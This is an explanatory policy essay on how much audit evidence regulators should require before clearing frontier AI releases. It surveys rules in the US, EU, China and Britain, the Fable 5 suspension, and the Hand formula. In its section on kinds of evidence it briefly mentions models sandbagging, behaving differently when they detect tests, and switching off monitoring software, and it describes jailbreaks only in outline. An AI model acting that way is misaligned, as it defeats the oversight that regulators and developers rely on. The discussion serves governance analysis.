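# How much audit evidence a regulator should require before clearing a frontier AI system

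## What it means to clear a frontier AI system

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with the safeguards and tools that its developer supplies. A handful of companies build such systems, and politicians in several countries want a say in whether they are released to the public. Clearance is a regulator's decision that a system may be released to users, with or without conditions. The regulator would base this decision largely on audits. An audit is an examination of a system or its developer by someone other than the team that built the system, and it ends in a stated finding. A clean audit is one that found no unacceptable danger. How many clean audits are enough depends on what the regulator is clearing and how the decision can go wrong.

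### The system, its developer and its release

A model is the trained program. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as one or more models plus the other components, such as a chat interface, that put them to practical use. The system also includes filters that block certain requests and tools that let the model browse the web or run code. A model that is harmless with its filters on can be dangerous with them off, so a clearance has to specify the whole system.

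Definitions of a frontier system differ. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, include any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used computing power in the framework it proposed to Congress in June 2026. According to Quartz (2026), that framework would apply to models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A regulator can estimate computing power before training begins but can measure capability only later. Brundage and colleagues prefer capability because it bears more directly on risk. But under their definition, a system leaves the frontier once it falls more than a year behind the best, even though it is no less dangerous than before.

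The developer is the company that trains the model from scratch or significantly extends an existing frontier model by further training or adding major new features. A firm that only builds an app on someone else's model is not a developer here.

Release means making the system available to people outside the developer. Usually the model stays on computers the developer controls and customers send it requests, so the developer can watch for abuse, tighten the filters or switch the system off. Some developers instead publish the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can then run the model, train the safeguards out of it and share copies that nobody can recall. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), no current method gives reliable assurance about a model released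 this way. An auditor therefore has to examine the worst version that a malicious user could make by further training, a point that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also stresses. Staged release, in which the developer gives partial access first and publishes the weights only if nothing alarming turns up, helps somewhat.

Internal use is what a developer's own staff and software do with a system before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. This stage carries risks too, since a thief may copy the weights of an unreleased model. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that mandatory risk assessment should cover internal training and use as well as release. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, he would also make developers wait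 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic plans to try 14 days. A regulator whose authority begins at release cannot control any of this. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, puts unsanctioned internal use first in its list of obstacles.

### The two errors, and model M

The regulator can err by clearing a dangerous system or by holding back a safe one. To compare the consequences of these errors, suppose a developer has asked to release a frontier AI system, M, and that before any audit there is a 5% chance that its release would lead to $100 billion in harm. This excludes harm that would have happened anyway, for example because an equally capable model is already on the market.

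Real systems are more complicated than this because they can also cause small or moderate harms. There is no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate the 5%. Releasing M either would lead to the harm or would not, and the 5% describes the regulator's uncertainty about which.

Of 1,000 systems about which the regulator knew exactly as much as it knows about M, 50 would be dangerous and 950 would be safe enough. Clearing them all would cause $5 trillion in harm, or $5 billion for each system cleared. Holding them all back would deprive the public of whatever the 950 safe systems could have done for medicine, software and everything else. Audits are supposed to separate the 50 from the 950, but they can make two kinds of error: a miss, when an audit of a dangerous system comes back clean, and a false alarm, when an audit reports a danger in one of the 950.

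Drug regulators have faced the same pair of errors for decades. After Congress tightened American drug law in 1962, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighed the risk of approving unsafe drugs against the risk of delaying life-saving ones and chose to emphasise evaluation before marketing, according to the history *Orphans in the Market*. A Hoover Institution commentary argues that officials' self-interest affects such choices because the two errors are so unequal. They may be unequal because journalists can find the people a bad drug harmed, but nobody can identify the people a withheld drug would have saved.

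Something similar has begun in AI. In July 2026 the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that frontier models in the United States had been evaluated, left the market and returned without anyone knowing what had made them too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. If so, outsiders cannot tell whether holding those models back was an error.

A regulator that asks for more tests is still choosing to keep the system off the market while they run. If that delay is a mistake, the regulator can end it by clearing the system. Clearing it a month late loses a month of its benefits. If the regulator wrongly clears a system that runs on the developer's own computers, it can order a withdrawal, but this does not undo the harm already done. If it wrongly clears a release of weights, the release cannot be reversed.

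### A gate or a power to stop

Under a gate, nobody may release a system until the regulator approves it. Under a power to stop, developers may release a system unless the regulator intervenes. The difference matters most when the regulator does nothing because it is short of staff or cannot decide. M then stays unreleased under a gate, but its developer may release it under a power to stop.

American drug law has tried both a power to stop sales and a requirement for approval. In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poisonous chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress made firms submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA intervened. The 1962 amendments required the FDA to approve a new drug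 before it could be sold, as the agency explains in a history of its drug regulation.

Current proposals for AI fall at different points between these. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would make developers submit new models for evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. But as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the evaluators could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. Khan concludes that such a requirement binds only as far as the agency has the staff and tools to keep up. Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the release of a system that fails its tests. This combines compulsory testing with a power to stop, and it becomes a gate only if developers must wait for an answer. In November 2026, according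 to the news site Libnanews, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton asked for something closer to a gate, an international authority modelled on drug control to which companies would supply evidence of benefits and harms before marketing.

Requiring clearance also changes what firms do before they apply for it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's veto, and they argue that each part strengthens the other. The regulator's standard is probably higher than the firm's own, so the firm has reason to test more than it otherwise would, and in the way the regulator wants. A firm that expects to seek approval for its next product has a further reason to behave well.

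Carpenter and Ezell nevertheless doubt that the drug model fits frontier AI if regulators apply it simplistically. With a drug, the regulated product is a molecule, and regulators mostly know which bad outcomes to look for and how to estimate their frequency. With frontier AI, it is hard to say what the product is, since a model changes and many parties build on it, and regulators can't assign probabilities to some of the harms. This last objection also applies to M's 5% and is a good reason to distrust precise figures. But the regulator must still rule on M, and in doing so it will treat the chance of harm as either low enough or too high.

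### Four kinds of evidence

**Tests of dangerous capabilities.** The auditor gives the model tasks that would matter to an attacker, such as breaking into a computer network or solving problems on the way to a biological weapon. In an uplift study, the auditor compares people who have the model's help with people who have, for example, only the internet. A clean result shows that this version of the model, with the tools and effort the testers used, did not reach a worrying level of capability. If that result holds up, it is very reassuring, because nobody can use the system for something it cannot do. But a better prompt, an added tool or a little more training might bring the ability out. The model may also have done less than its best, which researchers call sandbagging. Clean results also become less common as models improve. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies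 released new models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

**Attacks on safeguards.** Once a model has a dangerous ability, safety depends on the safeguards that keep users from it. Testers known as red teams try to get past these safeguards, for instance with prompts that trick the model into answering requests it should refuse. One success proves that the safeguards can be bypassed, but a clean result proves only that this team found no way through in the time and with the access it had. After release, far more people attack the safeguards, with no deadline, and new methods keep appearing. In 2024 *Certified Safe* counted many each month in the public academic literature alone. If a model's weights are about to become public, a clean result is very weak evidence of safety, since users can remove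 the safeguards instead of defeating them.

Some tests check whether a model misbehaves of its own accord when it has the chance. The auditor puts it in a simulated workplace, gives it a goal and leaves an opening, such as a way to fake the result or switch off the software that monitors it. A clean result shows only that the model did not take the opening in the situations the auditor thought of, and the model may act differently when it believes the situation is real. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has become more common, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangers could therefore go undetected before release.

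Audits can also miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model would switch off its monitor once in every 100,000 tasks. An auditor who runs 1,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing this happen. If customers gave the model a million tasks a day, it would switch off its monitor about ten times a day.

**Inspection of the developer's procedures.** The auditor reads risk assessments, incident reports and decision logs, interviews staff, and checks how well the company protects its model weights. No test of a model can cover these matters, and they determine whether anyone will notice trouble after release. A clean result shows that the developer has rules and follows them, but not that the rules are good. Khan observes that the annual audit in OpenAI's blueprint would test a company's compliance with its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. Good management also doesn't make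 a particular model safe. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging the whole from one part examined in isolation, and the error can occur when judging a company by its model or a model by its company.

All four kinds of evidence go out of date because developers constantly adjust models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

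### The safety case

Audit findings need an argument to connect them to a verdict. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers in safety-critical industries keep them up to date from early development until the system goes out of service. The developer typically writes the safety case, and auditors and the regulator look for weak steps in the argument.

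A safety case for M might run as follows. M cannot help anyone make a pathogen, because it failed the relevant tests even with its safeguards off. If those tests understated its skill, the filters would still stop dangerous requests, because a red team tried for weeks and got nothing through. If the filters failed, the developer would notice and close the account, because inspectors checked the monitoring. Each of these claims rests on an audit finding, and the regulator can ask how that finding might be wrong. The case also depends on the stated use. If the developer published M's weights, the arguments from filters and monitoring would no longer hold, and only the capability tests would support the case.

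The regulator should also ask whether a single cause could make several findings wrong at once. The field's vocabulary makes this harder.

### Two meanings of "independent"

Brundage and colleagues call auditors "independent" if they are third parties free from commercial or political influence, with no direct financial stake in the company and no payment that depends on the result. A company's own audit team does not qualify, even if it has some separation from the product teams. Bengio and colleagues instead use the word for safeguards, describing defence in depth as several layers of independent safeguards arranged so that the others remain if one fails.

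Two audits are independent in the statistical sense if their errors are unrelated, so that when one misses a danger, the other is no more likely to miss it. Suppose that each audit misses one dangerous system in ten. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss the danger in only one case out of a hundred. But if they always miss the same systems, that rises to one in ten, and the regulator learns nothing from the second audit.

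Two outside firms with no ties to M's developer could both rely on the same well-known test scenarios. If M recognises the scenarios and behaves well as a result, both firms will honestly report a clean result and be wrong for the same reason. Conversely, two of the developer's own employees might examine M by different methods, one by attacking its filters and the other by studying its internal workings. Neither is free of the developer's influence, but their errors may be unrelated unless the same manager puts pressure on both.

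## Who can hold back a release today, and on what evidence

In December 2026, M's developer could release it in the United States without anyone's permission. No law in the United States, Britain or the European Union requires a developer to get clearance before releasing a general-purpose model. China comes closest to requiring clearance, though its tests mostly concern the content of a chatbot's answers. Governments collect evidence about frontier systems, and some can order a developer to withdraw one. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which are meant to govern what American firms send abroad, to force two models off the market.

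The table compares the rules now in force with two proposals for an American federal law.

| Rules | Who gathers evidence, and how much | When | Who can stop a release | If the review is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Executive Order 14409 and the August framework | Federal agencies, with secret hacking tests; amount unpublished | Before release, for up to 30 days | Nobody | The developer may release |
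| US: export controls, as used on Fable 5 | No set amount; officials relied on a demonstration by outside companies | After release | Commerce Department | No deadline; the ban lasts until Commerce lifts it |
| US: September accord | The company's own team and an auditor it hires; no set amount | During training and after release | Only the company | No consequence |
| California and New York laws | The developer, which publishes its own risk assessments | Before release, then periodically | Nobody | The developer risks a penalty |
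| Illinois law | The same, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Before release, then periodically | Nobody | The developer risks a penalty |
| Proposed: FRONTIER Act | A licensed verifier, reporting at least every six months | On a schedule unconnected to releases | Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophic risk is imminent | The system stays available; an unrenewed emergency order lapses |
| Proposed: Anthropic's draft bill | Registered evaluators, periodically | On a schedule unconnected to releases | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The system stays available until the judge rules |
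| European Union | The developer and, in most cases, outside evaluators; no set number of tests | Before release and afterwards | European Commission | The developer may release |
| China | The developer or a firm it hires; at least 1,000 test questions, 90% of answers acceptable | Before public launch | Cyberspace Administration of China | The launch waits |
| Britain | The AI Security Institute, by agreement with the developer | Before and after release | Nobody | The developer may release |

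### The voluntary review in Washington

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, twelve days after rejecting a stronger draft. According to The Next Web, that draft would have imposed a 90-day review before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. Trump cancelled its signing ceremony because he feared the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology".

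The order he did sign, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency. Federal agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can hack, and the NSA's director decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", a selected group that gets the model early, partly to make critical infrastructure more secure.

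The tests therefore determine which models the government examines, but they don't restrict which models the public may use, because the order sets no pass mark for release and expressly rules out a mandatory licence. If the agencies want more than 30 days, the developer can refuse. The tests also cover only hacking, so M could complete the review without anyone checking whether it could help someone build a biological weapon.

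A White House official said in August that the framework for these reviews was complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House does not plan to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*), so only the companies that take part will know the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to regulating such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to pass them, but that reason does not apply to the procedure, such as how long a review takes and what the agencies do when they find something.

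The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a separate objection, that the NSA's director has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it, so no outside expert is in a position to catch an error. It proposes that research centres the government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while federal agencies keep the final decision. This would take longer, but those centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances.

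The review is officially voluntary, but Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, a lawyers' briefing, warns that it may prove close to mandatory, because a company that stays out risks harm to its reputation and attention from national security officials. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has agreements with developers that let it evaluate models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). OpenAI and Google had just seen what happened to Anthropic when they cooperated with the government in July. Forlini reports that OpenAI worked closely with the government before launching GPT-5.6, and that Google gave it early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber.

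### The Fable 5 suspension

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The two models have the same underlying capabilities (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic offered Mythos to a select group of users and Fable, which has more safeguards, to the general public. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

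According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic still warned at launch that narrower tricks would work and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

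The government's evidence against those thousands of hours was one method of getting past the safeguards. Anthropic says that officials described it only verbally, that it amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and that it exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any trick. The administration's account is much more serious. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the method made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking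 abilities.

The government was entitled to act on a single demonstration if the demonstration showed what Sacks said it did. The dispute is over how much more dangerous the jailbreak made Fable. Experimenters could test this by giving Fable and its rivals the same task, and Anthropic says it checked that other models could match the result. The government's case is vaguer because its letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic argued that if any narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything. This is probably right, because no company has safeguards that resist every attack.

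The legal basis was doubtful too. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell one company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. Rozenshtein calls the authority plausible and notes that nobody had used export controls on access to an AI model before. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. The letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users from a short list of countries but applied to all foreigners. Under the regulations, technology can be exported inside the United States only through its "release" to a foreigner, and someone who types a question to Fable never sees its weights or source code. Commerce may answer that access gives the technology away, because a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, a practice called distillation. But the department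 has held that merely potential access is not a release. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after restoring Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies the week before. Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. This was in effect a clearance, although the executive order issued four weeks earlier had disclaimed any such requirement. Because the two sides settled privately, the next company does not know what evidence would satisfy Commerce, a complaint that the Atlantic Council's *The Fable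 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* makes at length. Anthropic did promise to give federal testers its future frontier models before release. It also promised to develop, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is, which would have been useful on 12 June.

### The accord and the state laws

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business, along with OpenAI's president, signed a White House accord on safety. Infosecurity Magazine describes its four layers: controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives information from the other three. The accord creates no legal duty. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports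 that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood they had to police themselves.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor hired on 31 December could wait a month for the standards it needs to judge the company. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026), and a company can keep releasing models in the meantime. A bad report also does not reach the government automatically. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the administration's AI task force, has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the ability to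 verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

State laws are binding, but they govern disclosure. California and New York make the largest developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, assess their models against it and report serious incidents. California's law is meant to produce evidence for later policy, according to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), and it lets companies design their own safety practices while officials check their claims. Neither state requires an audit, but Illinois does under a law its governor signed on 7 July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, a developer with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent third party each year to examine whether it has substantially complied with the law, and must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

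The Illinois audits begin on 1 January 2028. The rest of the law takes effect a year earlier, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), which gives maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that could earn billions from M might treat those penalties as a business expense. More importantly, the audit, like the one in OpenAI's blueprint, checks only compliance, so a company could pass it even if M were dangerous.

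### Two proposals for a federal law

The most developed proposal in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July. It would have the Commerce Department license private auditors, called independent verification organisations. Any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. The auditor would examine the company's risk management, including its internal use of models, and report to the government at least every six months.

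Unlike the American rules now in force, the bill contains a test of how much safety is enough. The company's precautions must ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. M's potential harm is a hundred times that $1 billion threshold, and M would pass only if the verifier expected its benefits to exceed its expected harm of $5 billion. Under this test, a very useful system could pass with a higher risk than a less useful one.

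But the developer would not have to pass the test before releasing M. It would have to publish a report on M's risks no later than the release, and the verifier might not report until months later. A verifier who learned that an earlier finding no longer held would have seven days to tell the government, and 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending a system's release, development or internal use.

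Suppose the Secretary issued a provisional order against M, which would require only a preliminary determination. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary another 30 to decide. At the hearing the Secretary would have to show that the order is supported by "adequate evidence", which the bill doesn't define, but the Secretary or an officer the Secretary picks would also be the judge. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at the latest, two and a half times as long as the Fable controls lasted. Until then the developer would have little recourse, because courts could review the provisional order by itself only on constitutional grounds. To keep M off the market after that, the Secretary would need a full written finding and a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a new finding. If the department missed these deadlines, it would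 have to let M back on sale. Courts could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would block some repeats of the Fable letter, though perhaps not one based on a lesser danger. Another weakness is the coverage threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Officials could raise it but not lower it, so the law might not cover a dangerous model trained more efficiently.

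Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have tools to close gaps in a company's precautions before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill defines "imminent" more loosely than the word suggests, as a present or impending catastrophic risk, and M's risk might already qualify as "material". The Secretary would decide whether it did.

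Anthropic has been promoting its own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine developers and their frontier models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first and has a judge review the decision afterwards, whereas under Anthropic's draft the model would stay available until a judge agreed to stop it. This would protect companies from a hostile administration, which Anthropic has reason to want, but a slow court would leave a dangerous model in use. Charlie Bullock of the Institute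 for Law & AI called the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Neither proposal was close to passing at the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. The original would replace the state laws on frontier safety (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The rewritten version would replace only the less strict ones and would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Democrats won both chambers in November, which improves the prospects for stricter rules, but Trump can still veto them.

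### Europe, China and Britain

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers must evaluate the model, test it adversarially, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own, but they can release a model without independent evaluators if it is similar to one already shown to be safe or if an early search found nobody qualified.

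Signatories also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time they release it, but they need not wait for a reply. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These penalties are much larger than those the American states can impose. The EU requires checks before marketing only for AI in certain high-risk uses. Vietnam goes further with the systems it classes as high-risk, which must undergo audits and independent testing before deployment, according to Cooley.

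In China, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. In practice the filing works as a licence to launch. The national standard for the assessment, which grew out of a 2024 technical document, specifies how many tests are enough, which the American and European rules do not. The company, or an assessor it hires, must draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The tester must also draw at least 300 questions from a separate bank of questions that the model ought to refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. To guard against excessive caution, the model may refuse no more than 5% of another 300 questions that it ought to answer.

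With fixed numbers, a company knows when it has done enough, and an official can demand only so much. But these numbers suit the standard's main subject, which is unwanted text such as forbidden political content and discrimination. A chatbot can give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass. If even one of those answers were a working recipe for a pathogen, M would be dangerous. The rules also exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public, including those it uses internally.

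Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. It was among the bodies that attacked Fable's safeguards before launch. As of December 2026, no British statute obliges a developer to submit a model to the institute or lets the institute delay a release, so a developer can release a model before the institute finishes testing it.

### Should a developer have to wait for permission?

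Almost everyone in this dispute accepts that a government should be able to stop some releases. Amodei called for that power days before the government used a version of it on Anthropic. They disagree about whether a developer should have to wait for approval before releasing a system.

Supporters of a gate argue that a power to stop often works too late. Suppose M's developer published its weights on Monday and the Commerce Department discovered the danger on Tuesday. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly acted with it, but other people would already have copies of the weights. Opponents can reply that an emergency order also covers development and internal use, so the Secretary could act before release. But the Secretary would need to know of the danger in time. The bill provides for summaries of internal risks about every three months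 and verifiers' reports every six, and a developer could finish and publish a model in between.

Supporters also doubt that a company will hold back a model when it disagrees with the government. Anthropic submitted Fable to government testers but refused to take the model down when officials asked. Even if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, a voluntary system also leaves the decision to the company when it is wrong. Anthony Aguirre, head of the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, told CGTN (2026) that voluntary frameworks are not enough and that the government must have the power "to block the release" of systems that endanger national security.

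Opponents of a gate fear that officials would abuse it, and their best evidence is the Fable suspension. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. When the export letter arrived, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. In June an official who wanted to hurt a company had to write a letter and cite a regulation, but under a gate the official could do so by not replying to an application.

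The usual answer is that arbitrary orders are more likely when no statute governs them. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process, and the Atlantic Council wants Commerce to publish its criteria. Amodei proposes that outside assessors identify the danger, with protections against political favouritism. This answer is convincing about the Fable letter, which no public standard constrained, but less convincing about an official who stalls. A deadline would help, but the law must then settle whether silence after the deadline counts as approval, as it did in American drug law after 1938, or as refusal. A legislature could let silence clear a system the developer can still switch off, but never the publication of weights.

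Delay also harms safety in some ways. Anthropic says that people who defend computer systems use abilities like Fable's every day, so withholding the model from everyone deprives them of it too. A gate could reduce this harm by giving defenders access first. The executive order similarly gives trusted partners early access, and Mythos returned to selected American organisations before Fable returned to the public. That would not answer Kupor's objection that slowing American developers does nothing to slow their adversaries. A country can make foreign companies pass its gate before they sell a hosted service to its residents, but it has no practical way to keep out weights published abroad. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where physical chokepoints exist. That is too strong for hosted systems, because Anthropic's servers were a chokepoint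 and the company had shut off both models by midnight.

In the United States, a gate would also face a free-speech objection. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government forbids publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that export licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Legion Legaltech has made a similar argument about Fable, claiming that the model and its answers are "informational materials", a category that Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. Defenders of a gate can reply that the government would be regulating what a system can do, such as break into a power company's network, rather than any opinion it expresses. This reply works fairly well for a service that a company runs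 for paying customers, but less well for weights, because putting a file on the internet for anyone to read looks a lot like publishing. The free-speech objection is therefore strongest against controls on releasing weights, which is also where the argument for a gate is strongest, because nobody can reverse the release.

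## Setting the probability of harm that is low enough

A regulator has to decide how likely harm must be before it keeps a system off the market, whether it must approve systems before release or can only stop them. Testing cannot rule out harm entirely, so any regulator that clears some systems has a cut-off, even if it has never written one down.

### Deriving the threshold probability

Let B be what the public gains from the release of a safe system now, L what it loses from the release of a dangerous one, and p the probability that the system is dangerous. If the regulator holds the system back, the public gets neither. If the regulator clears it, the public gains B with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p. Clearing is therefore better on average when

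(1 − p)B > pL

Adding pB to both sides gives B > p(B + L), and dividing by B + L gives

p < B / (B + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability, the highest probability of serious harm at which clearing is still better than holding back.

If B is $100 million for M and the loss is still the stipulated $100 billion, the threshold is 0.1 divided by 100.1, or about 0.1%. M's 5% probability of harm is about fifty times the threshold. Clearing M would bring an expected gain of $95 million and an expected loss of $5 billion. With these figures, the regulator should be willing to hold back up to a thousand safe systems to stop one dangerous one.

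B is $100 million, even though M could earn billions, because it counts only what the public loses by waiting. This assumes that further tests would settle whether M is safe and that a safe M would then be released. If the regulator had to choose between releasing M today and banning it forever, B would be the total value of a safe M. If that were $10 billion, the threshold would rise to about 9%, and the regulator should clear M even at a 5% probability of harm. A regulator that can ask for more evidence should therefore be stricter than one that can't, though the value of one more audit has to be calculated separately.

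The threshold moves roughly in proportion to the ratio of B to L:

| Gain from releasing a safe system now | Loss of $10 billion | Loss of $100 billion | Loss of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| $100 million | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| $1 billion | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |

Before any audit, M fails in every cell but one. The regulator could be wrong by a factor of ten about either figure and still be right to hold M back for now. That error would matter much more if audits had lowered M's probability to 0.5%, because M would then fail if B were $100 million but pass if B were $1 billion.

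The benefit, B, is hard to estimate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that maritime regulators borrowed a figure from aviation for how much benefit justifies the risk of one death, and measured the benefit by company revenue. The paper points out that revenue may miss much of what AI contributes, such as advances in basic science. The benefit-risk test in the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, faces the same difficulty.

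### The Hand formula

American judges have had a version of this rule since 1947. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank with its cargo of flour while its attendant was ashore. The appeals judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. He reasoned that the owner was negligent if the burden of adequate precautions (B) was less than the probability that the barge would break away (P) times the gravity of the injury if it did (L). Hand concluded that, in a harbour crowded with wartime traffic, the owner should have had someone on board during working hours.

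In M's case the precaution is holding the system back, and the burden B is the benefit the public forgoes. Under Hand's formula, releasing M would be negligent if the probability of harm exceeded B/L, which is 0.1%, almost exactly the regulator's threshold. The two thresholds differ slightly because an attendant's wages are due whether or not the barge drifts, whereas the public loses B only if M is safe, so the regulator multiplies B by 1 − p. The difference is large only when B and L are similar. If they were equal, the regulator's threshold would be 50%, and no release would be negligent under Hand's formula.

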